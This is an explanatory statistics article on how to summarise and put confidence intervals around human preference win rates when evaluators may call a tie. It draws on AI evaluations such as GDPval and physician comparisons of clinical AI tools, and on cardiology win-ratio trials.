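# Confidence intervals for human preference win rates when evaluators can choose a tie

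## What does a preference evaluation with ties measure?

In a human preference evaluation, people compare the outputs of two AI systems and judge which is better. Researchers use it for work that has no answer key, such as medical advice, legal drafting or slide decks. Many studies also let the evaluator answer that neither output is better, so each comparison ends in a win, a tie or a loss for a given system. Studies usually report a win rate, which is a share of wins calculated from those counts. Other prompts or other experts would have given somewhat different counts, so careful researchers also report a confidence interval, a range that shows how far chance in the sampling could have moved the win rate. An analyst can drop ties, split them between the two systems or keep them as a separate outcome, and the choice affects both the win rate and its confidence interval.

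Expert evaluations tend to be small because expert judgment is slow and costly. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals from 44 occupations compared AI-made work products with human-made ones, and each comparison took over an hour on average. With only a few dozen or a few hundred ratings, chance plays a large part in the result.

### From prompts to counts

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenEvidence, a question-answering tool built for physicians, with three general-purpose models (OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8). The prompts were questions that physicians had typed into OpenEvidence during one week of June 2026. The organisers filtered out follow-up questions, non-English text and anything that might identify a patient, then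 sampled 100 questions from each of 36 specialties. Each time an evaluating physician received a question, the software drew two of the four systems at random and showed their answers side by side in random order.

Shuffling the answers' positions keeps position bias from favouring one system. If one system were always on the left and evaluators slightly favoured the left-hand answer, that bias would be counted as a preference for the system. The physicians also saw both answers in identical formatting with no vendor named, so that reputation would not influence their choices.

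Each physician then compared answers to a question in their own specialty by picking one of five options, from "A is much better" through "about equal" to "B is much better". The analysts excluded ratings that took under ten seconds and grouped the five options into win, tie and loss, counting "somewhat better" as a full win. When they reran the analysis and counted anything short of "much better" as a tie, OpenEvidence's win margin on accuracy (wins minus losses, as a share of all comparisons) fell from 24.7 to 9.6 percentage points. The answers and ratings were the same in both analyses, so whether a comparison is a tie depends partly on how the analysts group the options.

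A tie can also arise without an evaluator choosing it. In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026), raters scored an AI consultation and a human one separately, and equal scores counted as a tie. Of 115 paired ratings, the AI won 107, lost 5 and tied 3. Scores from a long rubric are seldom equal, and the AI's large lead made ties even less likely. Ties are far more common when evaluators can click an "about equal" button. On accuracy, the physicians preferred OpenEvidence to GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of comparisons and GPT-5.5 in 14.7%, so about 40% were ties. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) reports that ties are also more common on very easy and highly objective questions.

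In a hypothetical study with a similar share of ties, 100 experts each judge a different prompt, and system A finishes with 38 wins, 40 ties and 22 losses against system B. A wins 38% of all comparisons and 63% of the 60 decided ones (those that end in a win or a loss). Its win margin is 16 percentage points.

### What the counts estimate

The study uses the counts of wins, ties and losses to estimate three unknown probabilities. For a prompt drawn at random from the source and an expert drawn at random from the pool, A wins with probability $\pi_W$, ties with probability $\pi_T$ and loses with probability $\pi_L$. These are the only possible outcomes, so the probabilities sum to one. They depend on the source of prompts, the pool of experts and how the experts are asked, so there is no general probability that A beats B.

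Matsouaka and Coles (2020), in *Robust statistical inference for the matched net benefit*, set out the statistics for clinical trials in which researchers pair each treated patient with a similar untreated one and record which of the two fared better. The same model fits paired answers. If the $N$ comparisons are independent and the probabilities stay constant, the chance of exactly $W$ wins, $T$ ties and $L$ losses is

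$$P(W,T,L)=\frac{N!}{W!\,T!\,L!}\;\pi_W^{W}\,\pi_T^{T}\,\pi_L^{L}.$$

The powers give the probability of any one sequence of outcomes with those totals, and the fraction counts how many such sequences exist. This is the multinomial model, which here extends coin tossing from two possible outcomes to three.

The observed shares are unbiased estimates of the probabilities, which means that over many repeated studies they would average out to the true values. But even if the true probabilities were exactly 0.38, 0.40 and 0.22, the formula gives a chance of under 1% that a second study would produce the same three counts. A team with new prompts and new experts might well find 33 wins, 42 ties and 25 losses, and another team might find 42, 37 and 21.

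The standard error measures this scatter as the typical distance between an estimate and the true value due to random sampling. For a share $p$ of $N$ independent comparisons, it equals $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$, so for A's wins it is $\sqrt{0.38\times 0.62/100}$, or 4.9 percentage points.

| Outcome for system A | Count | Share | Standard error of the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win | 38 | 38% | 4.9 points |
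| Tie | 40 | 40% | 4.9 points |
| Loss | 22 | 22% | 4.1 points |

Four times as many comparisons would halve these errors. The errors are also linked because a comparison that ends in a win cannot end in a loss, so a study that happens to collect too many wins will tend to collect too few losses. Any method that compares wins with losses must account for this. The calculation also assumes that the comparisons are independent. This holds in the invented study because every expert judged one prompt, but it fails when one expert rates many answers.

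How wide a confidence interval should be also depends on what the claim covers. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes performance on the questions in a benchmark from performance across the broader universe of similar questions. Claims about the broader universe need wider intervals because the choice of questions adds another source of random variation. Two models can therefore differ clearly on a fixed set of questions without differing clearly beyond it. The same distinction applies to preference studies, where readers usually have the broader claim in mind because most of them care about the prompts they will write in the future.

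### Intervals, p-values and power

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a procedure designed to capture the true value in about 95% of repeated studies. The procedure's coverage is how often its intervals actually contain the true value, which can be less than 95% of the time. Matsouaka and Coles warn that the standard large-sample intervals contain the true value too rarely when a study is small or a share is near 0 or 1.

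The 95% is the share of intervals that would contain the true value if the procedure were repeated many times. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that any single interval either contains the true value or does not. If two studies estimate the same quantity equally precisely, the interval from one contains the estimate from the other only about 83% of the time, because both estimates have chance error, so the interval is not a 95% forecast of what the next team will find.

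A statistical test assesses the evidence against a null hypothesis, which here is usually that wins and losses are equally likely, however common ties may be. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as far from balance as the observed one, if the null hypothesis and every other assumption of the analysis were true. Suppose A wins eight of ten decided comparisons and B wins two. If each comparison were a fair coin toss, 112 of the 1,024 possible sequences would split at least that unevenly in either direction, so the p-value is 112/1,024, or 0.109. By convention, a result is statistically significant if its p-value is 0.05 or below, so A would need to win at least nine of the ten (a nine-to-one split has a p-value of 0.021).

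The calculation behind the figure of 0.109 assumes that the systems are equal, so the figure does not mean there is an 11% chance that they are. People often make this mistake. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, documents such misreadings even among people with advanced statistical training.

Power is the probability that a study detects a difference of a stated size if the difference exists. With the same ten comparisons, only a split of nine to one or ten to nil counts as significant. If A would in truth win 70% of decided comparisons, which is a large advantage, the study would reach one of those splits about 15% of the time and otherwise miss the difference. More data helps, though less than many people expect. Greenland and colleagues calculate that at 80% power, a common target, two studies of the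 same real difference will disagree, one significant and the other not, in 32% of cases.

### What no interval covers

All of these figures describe only chance variation under the assumptions of the analysis, so they don't reflect errors from asking the wrong questions or the wrong people.

Two evaluations from the summer of 2026, both using blinded physicians, reached opposite results. Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone had physicians rate answers to 100 real clinical questions, and the general-purpose models came out ahead of OpenEvidence. Feng and colleagues found that OpenEvidence did better, with a 95% interval for its accuracy lead of 18.4 to 30.8 points. Chance is a poor explanation for this disagreement, and Feng and colleagues point to the study designs instead. The NYU questions came from an institution's ChatGPT system and theirs from OpenEvidence, and physicians may well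 take different questions to different tools. In the NYU study, 12 reviewers at one institution scored each answer separately, whereas 149 physicians in 36 states compared pairs of answers in the Feng study.

Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that OpenEvidence also accused the NYU group of an undisclosed conflict of interest, while Oermann stood by the study and its disclosures. OpenEvidence itself ran the survey and paid the physicians in the study that it won, although outside researchers planned and carried out the analysis.

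The choice of experts can also change the estimate. OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians, and 149 (1.2%) completed the evaluation. The tool's accuracy lead was 33.8 points among physicians who already had an OpenEvidence account and 22.6 points among those who didn't. A panel with a different mix of the two groups would probably have produced a different overall lead. Recruiting ten times as many physicians in the same way would have narrowed the interval without making the panel more representative.

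It is hard to blind evaluators just by removing names. Patwardhan and colleagues concede that their experts may have recognised some models by style, because OpenAI's outputs often contained em dashes, Claude's often used the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. In the physician study, OpenEvidence's accuracy lead was 24.7 points when physicians saw the answers without citations and 35.7 points in a separate group that saw them with citations. The citations may have given the second group better grounds for judging accuracy, or they may have revealed which tool wrote each answer. We can't tell which from the ratings, and some of the difference between the groups may be due to chance.

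Even a perfectly run study of this kind records evaluators' opinions of answers. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a researcher at MIT, told Spichak there is not enough evidence to claim any of these systems will improve outcomes for patients.

### Preferred, no worse, or equivalent

Researchers may want to use the counts of wins, losses and ties to claim that A is preferred to B, that A is no worse than B, or that the two are equivalent. The same data can support one of these claims and leave another unresolved.

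To claim a preference, researchers need a result that would be surprising if wins and losses were equally likely. A lead alone is not enough, because one of two equal systems will nearly always finish a study ahead.

Asking whether A is "no worse" than B suits a team that wants to replace B with A because A is cheaper or faster. The team must rule out that A loses more often than it wins by an amount that matters, and must set that amount before seeing the data. It doesn't have to show that A wins more often. Only a difference in B's favor matters for this question. Greenland and colleagues recommend a one-sided test in a similar case, where a new drug has to be at least as good as the standard one.

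Showing equivalence requires more evidence, since the data must rule out an important difference in both directions. The team must choose an equivalence margin in advance, which is the largest difference it would consider unimportant, and then show that the true difference lies inside it. A high tie rate does not establish equivalence. In the invented study, 40 comparisons were ties, but A may have a real advantage in the other 60. Failure to find a preference does not establish equivalence either. Lee (2026) argues in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* that inconclusive evaluations often reflect too few judgments for the size of the difference. For example, if 20 comparisons end in 6 wins, 9 ties and 5 losses for A, no sensible test would find a preference, yet the result is compatible with a true lead of 30 points for A or 20 points for B.

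## Which number should be reported, and what does a tie mean?

Analysts have at least seven ways to turn counts of wins, ties and losses into a single number. In the invented study, where A has 38 wins, 40 ties and 22 losses, the four called "rates" range from 38% to 78%. All four are correct, but they measure different things, and they differ mainly in how they treat ties.

### Seven summaries of the same counts

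With $W$ wins, $T$ ties and $L$ losses in $N$ comparisons, the seven summaries are:

| Summary | Calculation | Value for A | Value if neither system is preferred | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | $W/N$ | 38% | 30% in this study | How often do experts prefer A outright? |
| Decided win rate | $W/(W+L)$ | 63.3% | 50% | When an expert has a preference, how often is it for A? |
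| Half-credit win rate | $(W+T/2)/N$ | 58% | 50% | How often would A win if a coin toss settled every tie? |
| Win-or-tie rate | $(W+T)/N$ | 78% | 70% in this study | How often do experts rate A at least as good as B? |
| Win margin | $(W-L)/N$ | +16 points | 0 | How much more often does A win than lose? |
| Win ratio | $W/L$ | 1.73 | 1 | How many wins does A have for each loss? |
| Win odds | $(W+T/2)/(L+T/2)$ | 1.38 | 1 | How many wins for each loss, with ties split evenly? |

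To interpret any of these numbers, a reader needs to know which value would mean "no preference". That value is fixed for five of them, but for the raw win rate and the win-or-tie rate it depends on the share of ties. Here 40% of the comparisons were ties, so "no preference" would be a raw win rate of 30% and a win-or-tie rate of 70%.

Some of the summaries carry the same information on different scales. Fang, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference with Win Statistics in Cluster-Randomized Trials with Hierarchical Composite Outcomes*, set out the relations for clinical trials, where researchers call the win margin the "win difference" or "net benefit" and the half-credit win rate the "desirability of outcome ranking". Write $w$, $t$ and $l$ for the shares of wins, ties and losses. Because the shares sum to one,

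$$w+\frac{t}{2}=w+\frac{1-w-l}{2}=\frac12+\frac{w-l}{2}.$$

The half-credit win rate is therefore one half plus half the win margin, which for A is 50% plus 8 points, or 58%. If $D$ is the margin, the win odds are $(1+D)/(1-D)$, which for A is 1.16/0.84 = 1.38. Any one of the margin, the half-credit rate and the win odds is enough to calculate the other two without the counts. The decided win rate and the win ratio can also be calculated from each other. A's win ratio of 1.73 means that it wins 1.73 out of every 2.73 decided comparisons, or 63.3%.

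To get from the decided win rate $d$ to the margin, an analyst also needs the tie rate:

$$D=(1-t)(2d-1)=0.60\times 0.267=0.16.$$

The half-credit rate is an average of the decided win rate and 50%, weighted by the shares of decided and tied comparisons. Each extra tie moves it towards 50% but does not change the decided win rate.

The five summaries with a fixed "no preference" value always put the same system ahead, but they can differ on the size of its lead. Suppose a third system, C, is also compared with B 100 times and gets 10 wins, 88 ties and 2 losses. C's win ratio (5) and decided win rate (83%) are far better than A's, but its win margin is 8 points, half of A's. Replacing B with A improves the answer more often than replacing B with C, but it also makes the answer worse far more often (22 times in 100, compared with 2), so a hospital might sensibly choose C while a marketing team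 might choose A.

### Two traps

When ties are allowed, a system can be preferred with a raw win rate below 50%, though this looks like a defeat to people used to contests with two outcomes. A won 38% of its comparisons and B won 22%, so A is the preferred system. With a tie rate of $t$, two equally preferred systems would each have a raw win rate of $(1-t)/2$, which is 30% in this example.

The win-or-tie rate is misleading in the opposite direction. A's is 78% and B's is 62%, which add up to 140% because both systems get full credit for every tie. B's maker could truthfully advertise that experts found B "as good or better" in 62% of comparisons, although B lost more often than it won. Two equally preferred systems would each score $(1+t)/2$.

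A's win-or-tie rate is 100% minus B's raw win rate, so a press officer can pick a low or a high figure from the same data without changing the analysis. Neither the raw win rate nor the win-or-tie rate is reliable for ranking systems whose tie rates differ. A system with 5 wins, 80 ties and 15 losses has a win-or-tie rate of 85%, above A's 78%, even though it lost three times as often as it won.

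### GDPval and the win-or-tie rate

GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, is the best-known current use of the win-or-tie rate. Patwardhan and colleagues built it from 1,320 tasks and released 220 of them. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable made by an experienced professional. An expert in the same occupation reads the request and ranks the unlabelled deliverables. The team sampled each model three times per task and assigned three graders to each sample, which gives each model nine comparisons per task and 1,980 across the 220 released tasks. These contain less information than 1,980 independent comparisons would, because the same tasks and outputs recur.

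In the original paper, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with wins or ties in 47.6% of comparisons. In a 2026 conference poster, Patwardhan and colleagues put the top model at about 74% and describe several models as above "the 50% parity line". That line marks parity only if there are no ties. A model with a win-or-tie rate of 50% has lost half its comparisons and, if there were any ties, has won fewer than half.

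The win-or-tie rate determines the loss rate, which allows some conclusions even when the tie rate is unknown. Claude Opus 4.1 lost 52.4% of its comparisons, so graders preferred the human work overall whatever the tie rate was. A model with a win-or-tie rate of 74% lost 26%, so it was ahead of the professionals unless ties made up 48% or more of the comparisons, which is high but possible.

Scores have since risen enough to make the direction fairly clear. The results table in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), from April, lists these win-or-tie rates:

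| Model | GDPval, wins or ties |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 82.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |

GPT-5.5 lost 15.1% of its comparisons, and it would trail the professionals only if more than 69.8% were ties. Its lead could still be anywhere from near zero to about 70 points, depending on how many of the other comparisons were wins rather than ties. The table has no confidence intervals. If the score rests on the 220 public tasks and each task counts as one independent observation, its standard error is about 2.4 points, larger than the 1.9-point gap between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, for a later flagship model, has no GDPval score in its results tables.

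The public GDPval leaderboard is more informative than the release table. It reports both a win rate and a wins-plus-ties rate, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch's own chart shows the win rate by default. When both rates come from the same comparisons, a reader can subtract the win rate from the wins-plus-ties rate to get the tie rate.

There is a good argument for reporting the win-or-tie rate when the question is whether a model could replace a professional. An employer who is equally happy with either deliverable loses nothing by taking the cheaper one. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which estimates the economic value of AI work per unit of energy, applies this reasoning to GDPval tasks. It counts the full dollar value of a task if the AI output wins or ties, and nothing if it loses.

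How much depends on the treatment of ties becomes clear from the time savings that Patwardhan and colleagues estimate. In one of their scenarios, a professional reviews the model's output and redoes the task if the output falls short. The expected time is

$$M+R+(1-w)H,$$

where $M$ is the model's working time, $R$ the review time, $H$ the time a professional needs for the whole task, and $w$ the model's win rate, which the paper defines as how often graders rate its deliverable better than the human one. On average $R$ was 109 minutes and $H$ was 404. Take a model with A's record of 38% wins and 40% ties against professionals, and leave out its own working time. If the professional redoes the task after every tie, the expected time is 359 minutes, a saving of 11%. If the professional accepts ties, it is 198 minutes, a saving of 51%.

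A loss does not always mean the work is unusable either. When other experts re-examined a set of GPT-5's losses, their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar". They rated roughly 29% as bad or catastrophic, and in about 23% they disagreed with the first grader and preferred the model's version. An employer who wants to know how often the output is usable would do better to ask graders directly than to infer it from wins and ties.

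### The dispute over ties in medicine

Cardiologists and statisticians disagree in print about whether the main reported number should leave out ties. The dispute is about the win ratio, which Stuart Pocock's group introduced in 2012 for trials whose outcomes differ in seriousness. To calculate it, researchers compare every treated patient with every control patient, starting with the most serious outcome, such as death. If neither patient did better on that outcome, they move to the next one, and they record a tie if no outcome separates the pair.

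The TRILUMINATE trial randomised 350 patients with a leaking heart valve to a repair device or to medical therapy. *Fallacies of Using the Win Ratio in Cardiovascular Trials* (Ajufo, Nayak and Mehra, 2023) reports 11,348 wins for the device, 7,643 losses and 11,634 ties. The win ratio is 1.48, but splitting the ties evenly gives win odds of 1.28.

Ajufo and colleagues argue that the figure of 1.48 overstates the benefit because it describes only the 62% of pairs with a winner. The gap between the two measures grows with the tie rate. In PARADISE-MI, a trial of two heart drugs in which about 71% of pairs were ties, a win ratio of 1.17 corresponds to win odds of only 1.05. Ajufo and colleagues add that ties matter most in trials meant to show that one treatment is no worse than another, because a tie there may be evidence that the two work equally well. They recommend the win odds in most cases.

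Pocock, Gregson and colleagues (2024), in *The win ratio in cardiology trials*, accept that ties matter but don't recommend the win odds, which move closer to 1 as ties become more common and which they think offer little insight. In their view, any relative measure needs an absolute one beside it, so they recommend reporting the win ratio together with the win difference, which for TRILUMINATE is 12.1 points. The win ratio is easy to interpret for pairs with a winner. In PARTNER, a trial of a valve implant, it was 1.87, so the treated patient did better in an estimated 65% of such pairs.

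Win odds of 1.28 and a win difference of 12.1 points are the same result on different scales, so both sides want readers to have a number that includes ties. They disagree about whether to also report one that excludes ties. If a paper has room for two numbers, the advice of Pocock and colleagues to report both is better, since readers learn how lopsided the preferences were and how much of the sample they cover. But headlines and leaderboards usually have room for only one, and a win ratio or decided win rate reported alone is easy to mistake for a statement about every comparison. For a single number, Ajufo and colleagues have the stronger case for including ties, though the win difference is easier to read than win odds.

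Both measures also depend on how large a difference researchers require for a win. In TRILUMINATE, a patient's quality of life counted as improved only after a gain of at least 15 points on a questionnaire, so two patients who gained 16 and 40 points tied on that measure. Another trial, EMPULSE, required a difference of 5 points between patients, and its investigators repeated the analysis with thresholds from "any difference" up to 15 points. As they lowered the threshold, the win ratio shrank slightly, presumably because small differences split more evenly between the groups. The win margin can instead grow when the threshold is lowered. In the physician study by Feng and colleagues, which used the win margin as its primary outcome, a stricter definition of a win cut OpenEvidence's margin by more than half.

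### What an evaluator may mean by a tie

An expert who clicks "about equal" may see no difference between two answers, or may see clear differences that balance out, such as one answer being more thorough and the other easier to follow. Some experts click it because they can't decide, perhaps for lack of time or knowledge, and others because both answers are bad. The reason matters to someone choosing a system. If the answers are indistinguishable, they can choose on price. If the answers have different strengths, some users may care a great deal which one they get. If both are bad, the right choice may be to use neither system, but a win-or-tie rate would count the comparison as a success for both.

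Clear instructions can narrow what a tie means. *GDPval-AA*, a variant of GDPval, uses an AI judge, and the prompt in *WorkFactory* (2026) allows the judge to call a tie only if two submissions are equivalent overall or the evidence can't support a preference. The judge may not call a tie just because the submissions have different strengths. Human evaluators who see only a button marked "about equal" have to decide for themselves what counts as a tie, and two experts may decide differently.

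Ties between two bad answers are the easiest to separate from other ties, because organisers can add a button for them. In *Ideation Arena*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked 105 computer science researchers to compare research ideas from 24 AI systems. The experts could choose either idea, "Tie" or "Both Bad". They chose "Both Bad" in 0.4% of comparisons for the six highest-ranked systems and in 4.5% for the six lowest. The main ranking treated these verdicts as draws, and the order of the systems hardly changed when the team modelled them separately. A buyer would still want to know the "Both Bad" rate, since it was about ten times as high for the lowest-ranked group as for the highest.

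Organisers can also remove the tie option and make evaluators choose. This doesn't remove the ties, which end up among the wins and losses where nobody can find them. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, prove that forced choices can't reveal how many ties there would have been. If an undecided evaluator picks A with probability $a$, A's share of the forced choices is

$$q=\pi_W+a\,\pi_T,$$

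and many combinations of wins and ties produce the same $q$. Suppose undecided experts pick at random, so that $a$ is one half. A forced-choice result of 58 to 42 could then come from a population with 38% wins, 40% ties and 22% losses. It could equally come from one with no ties at all, or from one with 16% wins, 84% ties and no losses. In this last population no expert really prefers B, yet B collects 42 votes.

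By the same equation, the half-credit win rate is the win rate a forced-choice study would produce on average if undecided evaluators chose between the two options with equal probability.

### Preferences between identical samples

People can also state a preference between two things that don't differ. Food researchers have tested this by giving people two identical samples and asking which they prefer, with "no preference" as an allowed answer. Christensen, Ennis and colleagues (2014) report in *Paired preference data with a no-preference option* that a sizable proportion still state a preference, and that the proportion can vary with the type of product.

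Daniel Ennis and John Ennis proposed in 2012 that researchers measure the proportion of people who state a preference between identical products, and use it as a benchmark for each type of product. They called this benchmark an identicality norm. Suppose that 60% of people state a preference between identical cups of coffee, split evenly between the cups. A company then tests two different coffees and finds that 45% of people prefer one, 45% prefer the other and 10% have no preference. The win margin is zero, so a test of wins against losses would not detect a difference. But 90% of people stated a preference, far above the 60% norm, which suggests that people do taste a difference but disagree about which coffee is better.

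The method's weakness is that the norm is itself an estimate. Christensen and colleagues, who include both Ennises, found that the original test gives too many false positives unless the norm comes from a very large sample. In a simplified example, a norm of 60% from 100 people has a standard error of 4.9 points, and so does the share in a new study of 100 people. The difference between them has a standard error of 6.9 points. An analyst who treats the norm as exact will use 4.9 instead and declare a difference in about 17% of studies where none exists, rather than the intended 5%. Christensen and colleagues compared five alternative tests and found two that control the false positive rate at the sample sizes typical of recent research and also have high power.

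The tasting experiments are a reason not to treat every decided comparison as a considered judgment, although an expert who reads two legal briefs has more to go on than someone sipping coffee. Suppose that 30 of the 60 decided comparisons in the invented study were guesses, split 15 to 15. The other 30 would be 23 wins and 7 losses, so A's decided win rate among experts with a real preference would be 77% rather than 63%. The win margin is less sensitive to guessing because fair guesses add equally to wins and losses on average. The expected margin is 16 points whether undecided experts guess or click "about equal".

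Evaluators of AI systems could measure their own norm by including some pairs of identical answers. If experts also stated a preference in 60% of those pairs, the 40% tie rate between A and B would be no evidence that the systems' answers differ. The only evidence of a difference would be the imbalance between 38 wins and 22 losses.

### How common ties are

Tie rates vary widely between recent evaluations, and they also vary within a single study according to the quality that evaluators judge.

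| Evaluation | Evaluators and material | Tie rate |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Physicians, accuracy of medical answers | About 40% |
| *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* | Website users, general chatbot answers | Roughly 30–40% |
| Chen and colleagues | Researchers, AI-generated research ideas | 10.6% on overall quality, 19.2% on significance |

People also rarely call ties between written arguments. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) describes 13,952 human comparisons with tie rates of 14.4% for logic, 15.6% for dialectic (roughly, how well an argument contributes to a debate) and 17.6% for rhetoric.

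The subject matter probably explains part of the spread in tie rates. Two medical answers can both be accurate, but two research ideas will nearly always differ in something an expert cares about. The tie rate also depends on what evaluators are asked to judge. In the study by Chen and colleagues, it was 14.8% for specificity, 16.0% for novelty and 18.3% for feasibility. It was lowest for overall quality, perhaps because an expert can base an overall preference on any difference, while most differences are irrelevant to feasibility.

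Chen and colleagues interpret the high tie rate for significance as a sign that an idea's potential impact is more subjective than its other qualities. Their data give little support for this. When two or more experts judged the same pair, they agreed on significance 56.5% of the time, nearly as often as on overall quality (56.8%) and more often than on novelty or feasibility. The competing ideas may instead have often been equally significant, since every system worked from the same papers on the same problem.

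Whatever the cause, these differences make raw win rates hard to compare across questions. Two equally preferred systems would each have a raw win rate of 44.7% on overall quality and 40.4% on significance, so a system with 42% on both would trail its opponent on overall quality but lead on significance.

AI judges differ from people, and from one another, in how they use ties. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 called a tie on only 4.25% of single-turn questions from a public chatbot comparison site and had great difficulty recognising the ones people had called ties. On the written arguments, the small model Mistral-7B called ties in up to 92% of comparisons. An AI judge's tie rate is therefore a poor guide to how often experts would see no difference.

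### Easy prompts or equal systems?

It is natural to read a tie as evidence that two systems are equally good. Many rating systems build this assumption in. Chatbot Arena, the public site where users put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer, gives each chatbot a rating similar to a chess player's. In the Elo system used in chess, the update after each contest is

$$r_{\text{new}}=r_{\text{old}}+K(y-E),$$

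where $E$ is the score expected from the current ratings, $K$ sets the size of the adjustment, and $y$ is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and one half for a draw. A stronger system expected to score 0.7 loses rating points when it draws, and its weaker opponent gains them.

*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* tested this assumption on about 160,000 votes from three arena data sets. It recalculated the ratings without updating them after draws, then used them to predict the result of each next contest, including draws. Prediction accuracy improved by 0.5% to 3% on average, depending on the rating system. Dropping the same number of contests at random brought no improvement, so the gain didn't come simply from using less data.

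They found that similarity between the two systems' ratings hardly predicted a draw. Only the most mismatched tenth of pairings had fewer draws than the rest, by 4% to 11%. The type of question mattered more. GPT-4.1 rated the difficulty and subjectivity of 3,000 questions from 0 to 5, and draws were 37% more likely on questions with a difficulty of 0 and 35% more likely on those with a subjectivity of 0. If 35% of ordinary questions ended in a draw, about 48% of the very easy ones would. Draws were not significantly more common on hard questions, on which both systems might fail.

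This is good evidence that we can learn little from a draw about whether two systems are equal overall. The evidence that easy questions cause draws is weaker. An AI model rated the questions' difficulty, and the effect appeared only for the questions rated easiest, so most draws must have other causes.

Easy prompts can still greatly change a reported result. Suppose the organisers of the invented study add 100 very easy prompts that all end in ties, so that A has 38 wins, 140 ties and 22 losses.

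| Summary for A | Original 100 prompts | With 100 easy prompts added |
|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 38% | 19% |
| Decided win rate | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| Half-credit win rate | 58% | 54% |
| Win-or-tie rate | 78% | 89% |
| Win margin | +16 points | +8 points |

Both columns are correct. If half of what users ask is very easy, A will give them a better answer less often than the original study suggests, and the margin of 8 points describes their experience well. If the easy questions are there only because they were quick to write, the margin understates A's advantage on the work that matters. The decided win rate is the same in both cases, which makes it useful for comparing studies with different shares of easy questions, but it doesn't show that A's advantage now affects fewer users.

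### Why all three counts should be published

No single summary is enough to calculate the others. A margin of 16 points is compatible with any tie rate from zero to 84%, and a decided win rate of 63% is compatible with almost any tie rate. With the counts of wins, ties and losses, or their percentages and the total number of comparisons, a reader can calculate every number in this section and choose the one that fits the decision. An employer thinking of replacing a professional's work might want the win-or-tie rate, while a developer choosing between two versions of a model might want the margin.

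The win margin is the best headline number. A margin of zero always means no preference, ties stay in the denominator, and the margin doesn't change on average if undecided evaluators guess between the two outputs with equal probability. The tie rate should appear next to it, along with the exact wording of the tie option and any regrouping of answers, such as counting "somewhat better" as a tie. If evaluators could reject both outputs, those verdicts should be counted separately.

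Publishing the counts also protects against mistakes in later analysis. Someone who sees only a half-credit rate of 58% from 100 comparisons may test 58 wins against 42 losses, as if 100 experts had expressed a preference when only 60 did. Readers also need the counts to calculate a confidence interval for a win margin, because its precision depends on the number of ties.

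## How is an interval calculated for a single share, such as wins among decided comparisons?

In the invented study, the raw win rate (38 of 100), the win-or-tie rate (78 of 100) and the decided win rate (38 of 60) are all yes-or-no proportions. Each has $X$ successes in $n$ observations, and the observed share $\hat p=X/n$ estimates an unknown true share $p$. If the observations are independent and $p$ stays constant, $X$ follows the binomial distribution, which is the multinomial model with two outcomes instead of three. The half-credit win rate needs other formulas because it counts a tie as half a success.

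Statisticians have proposed many intervals for a yes-or-no share. These intervals agree closely when a study is large and the share is near 50%, but they can differ a great deal when the study is small or the share is close to 0% or 100%.

### The Wald interval

Introductory textbooks nearly all teach the Wald interval:

$$\hat p\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

The square root is the standard error of the share. The multiplier $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval because 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre. The bell curve applies because the central limit theorem implies that a share calculated from many independent observations roughly follows one, centred on the true share.

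For 38 wins in 60 decided comparisons, the share is 63.3% and the standard error is 6.2 points. The interval extends 12.2 points on each side, from 51.1% to 75.5%.

Suppose instead that A wins all ten of ten decided comparisons. Then $\hat p(1-\hat p)=1\times 0=0$, so the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. This implies that A always wins, which ten comparisons can't establish. With nine wins out of ten, the interval runs from 71.4% to 108.6%, even though a share can't exceed 100%.

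Both failures occur because the Wald formula calculates the standard error from the observed share, whereas the true standard error depends on the true share, which is unknown. If the true share is 80%, about 11% of studies with ten comparisons will produce ten wins, and the interval in each of those studies will have zero width and miss the true share.

### The Wilson and Agresti–Coull intervals

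Edwin Wilson's interval of 1927 avoids the substitution. It consists of every candidate value of $p$ that is compatible with the data, where the standard error comes from the candidate itself:

$$|\hat p-p|\le z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

If A's true decided win rate were 50%, the standard error with 60 comparisons would be 6.5 points. The observed 63.3% is 13.3 points away, or 2.07 standard errors, so the interval excludes 50%. If the true rate were 75%, the standard error would be smaller, at 5.6 points, and the observed rate would be 2.09 standard errors away. The interval therefore excludes 75% too, although the Wald interval includes it.

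There is no need to try candidates one at a time. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in $p$, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

$$\frac{X+z^2/2}{n+z^2}\pm\frac{z}{n+z^2}\sqrt{n\hat p(1-\hat p)+\frac{z^2}{4}}.$$

For 38 wins in 60 decided comparisons, the 95% Wilson interval is 50.7% to 74.4%. Since $z^2$ is 3.84, its centre is $(38+1.92)/(60+3.84)$, or 62.5%, as if the study had nearly two more wins and two more losses. These extra observations move the centre towards 50%, but have less effect in larger studies. For ten wins out of ten, the upper end is 100% and the lower end is $n/(n+z^2)=10/13.84$, or 72.2%.

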